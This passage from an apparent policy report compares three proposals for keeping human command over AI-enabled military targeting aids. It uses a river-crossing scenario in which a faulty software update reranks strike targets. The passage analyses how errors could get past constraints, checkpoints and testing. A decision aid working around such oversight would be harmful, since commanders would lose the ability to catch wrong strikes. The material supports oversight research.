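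Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that "control" is the wrong goal. They say it assumes machines with little autonomy and a person who manages each machine's actions, and becomes a handicap as machines grow more capable. They draw on Australian doctrine, which treats control as a narrower authority than command, concerned with carrying out orders. A commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and her work is to decide and lead.

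Hepworth and colleagues propose commanding AI-enabled systems in a way similar to mission command, a practice that goes back to the Prussian army and that NATO has adopted as its command philosophy. Under mission command, a commander states her intent, which covers the purpose, method and desired end of an operation, and decides how much risk to accept. She also assigns roles, sets constraints and monitors progress, but subordinates choose how to carry out the task.

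Before the river crossing, the division's commander might write: "Stop rocket fire on the bridge until noon. Strike no building on evidence older than 48 hours without a new image." Engineers build the second sentence into the aid as a constraint on every version. After the update, the headquarters still scores 91, but the aid withholds it from the staff until a drone has photographed it. The aid sends them the rocket launcher as a target without delay, and nobody has to wake the commander.

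This constraint has an advantage over a checkpoint because it deals with the error even if nobody notices it. However, it needs dates, and the faulty feed has been losing them. The engineers must decide beforehand how the aid handles an undated nomination. If the aid holds it back, the constraint still works, but the staff may lose good targets. If the aid treats it as new, the headquarters could still get past the constraint.

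Rules written from a commander's intent may also fail to fit a new situation. For example, a column of refugees might stop next to the launcher five minutes after the drone films the launcher. The evidence is fresh and the launcher is not a building, so the nomination still satisfies both sentences. Or the engineers might abandon the crossing at 04:00 while the aid keeps ranking targets for a bridge they no longer plan to build. In either case, a lieutenant who understood the purpose would probably ask for new orders.

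Hepworth and colleagues do not claim that a machine can replace that lieutenant. They assess whether machines can meet the principles of mission command, and for several of them they answer "Yes and No", depending on the machine's role and its relation to the people around it. Monitoring is also part of mission command, so the commander is supposed to notice when the situation changes and revise her intent. That is a fair reply, but monitoring takes up some of the time she saved by delegating.

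Australian doctrine bases trust between a commander and her subordinates on competence at the assigned task. A captain who performed well yesterday is much the same person today, but the ranking aid's scoring rule has changed since the staff came to trust it. Under mission command, the officer responsible for the aid should therefore hear about every update, even if the commander hears only about those that conflict with her intent.

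### The AutoPractices toolkit

The third proposal, *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), begins long before the operation. It comes from the AutoPractices Project, a research team led by Ingvild Bode, whose work on distributed agency appeared earlier in this report. It applies to decision aids as well as weapons, so it fits the division's problem better than Directive 3000.09 does.

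The toolkit defines human agency as three abilities: to understand a system and reasonably foresee its effects, to deliberate and choose a suitable action in time, and to act in a way that can affect the system's use. At 06:00, the day-shift officer may have time to think about the headquarters, and she can reject it. But she lacks the first ability, because she believes the aid still favours fresh evidence.

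The toolkit organizes its practices by the nine stages of a life cycle, from before development to review, reuse or retirement. It recommends setting limits early, keeping developers and users in contact, and training people throughout. Each armed force is supposed to work out its own concrete methods.

For the division, the early work might start with a rule that the scoring formula stays fixed during an operation unless the commander agrees to change it. The purchasing office would put that rule in the contract and require the supplier to keep the previous version ready. Testers would run the update on yesterday's 200 nominations and see the headquarters move to the top of the ranking. If they still thought the update worthwhile, the notice to the division would include one sentence saying that old evidence will no longer lower a target's score.

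During the operation, the staff would need ways to cross-check, contest and document what the aid produces. An officer cross-checks the headquarters against a recent image or another source that the aid didn't use to score it. She can contest its rank by putting it on hold, and the developers have to answer her. The staff documents her objection, the answer and the version of the aid in use, so that the next shift has a record to work from.

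Testing could delay a useful repair for days, and nine stages involve many people who may each assume that someone else has checked. According to the project, setting limits early allows people to make meaningful choices later, and most of the work in this example does take place before the operation. But war produces faults that nobody tested for. The division still needs one named officer who can stop an update at 02:00, because even a good procedure could leave the decision to the supplier if no one is in charge of it.

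### How the designs divide the work

The following comparison shows how each design could work in the division's case if the staff had prepared for it.

| | SYNTHComm | Meaningful Human Command | AutoPractices toolkit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who hears about the update | The duty officer, if ranking changes trigger a checkpoint | The officer responsible for the aid; the commander if it conflicts with her intent | Testers first, then users, before installation |
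| Who can stop or reverse it | The commander or her delegate | The responsible officer, within the commander's intent; the commander at any time | The officer named in advance; users can contest it |
| What record remains | A log of the version and the decision | The written intent, its revisions and any reported conflict | Test results, the notice, objections and answers |
| How long it takes | 16 minutes with three officers | No wait for the launcher; time to photograph the headquarters | Hours or days before installation, and little afterwards |

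The division could combine these designs by testing updates in advance, using the commander's intent as a constraint to block old evidence, and keeping a checkpoint for changes that get past both. That would give it three chances to catch the error, unless the lost time stamps caused both the test and the constraint to fail.

None of the three specifies how the commander would learn about targets that the update moved down the list. The headquarters is easy to notice because it is now at the top. But no one would work on a launcher that had fallen from 38th to 45th that hour, and its rockets might reach the bridge. In the example, the officers would catch this at the checkpoint only because they compared both lists, including the 12 nominations that had dropped out.

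### Have the designs worked in practice?

None of these designs appears to have been tested in operations or realistic trials. Annett and Giordano mention no trial of SYNTHComm. Hepworth and colleagues illustrate Meaningful Human Command with an imagined operation that they consider technologically feasible. The AutoPractices team collected the views of 49 experts through surveys, interviews and workshops, then revised the toolkit in response. This can show whether experts find the advice sensible, but not whether a tired staff officer would follow it.

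The proposals are not fully independent either, because two of the four people who developed Meaningful Human Command, Adam Hepworth and Zena Assaad, also contributed to the AutoPractices toolkit.

Some of the components are better supported by evidence. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps switched off detection algorithms that were failing, which showed that users can stop a faulty aid if they have the knowledge and permission, though these soldiers had the developers nearby.

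The Air Force could test much of the rest in a future DASH experiment, where developers already change software between runs. Every crew would receive the same faulty ranking update halfway through, but only half would get a notice and a comparison of the two lists. The organisers could count how many crews rejected the outdated headquarters entry, how long they took, and how many launchers escaped in the meantime.
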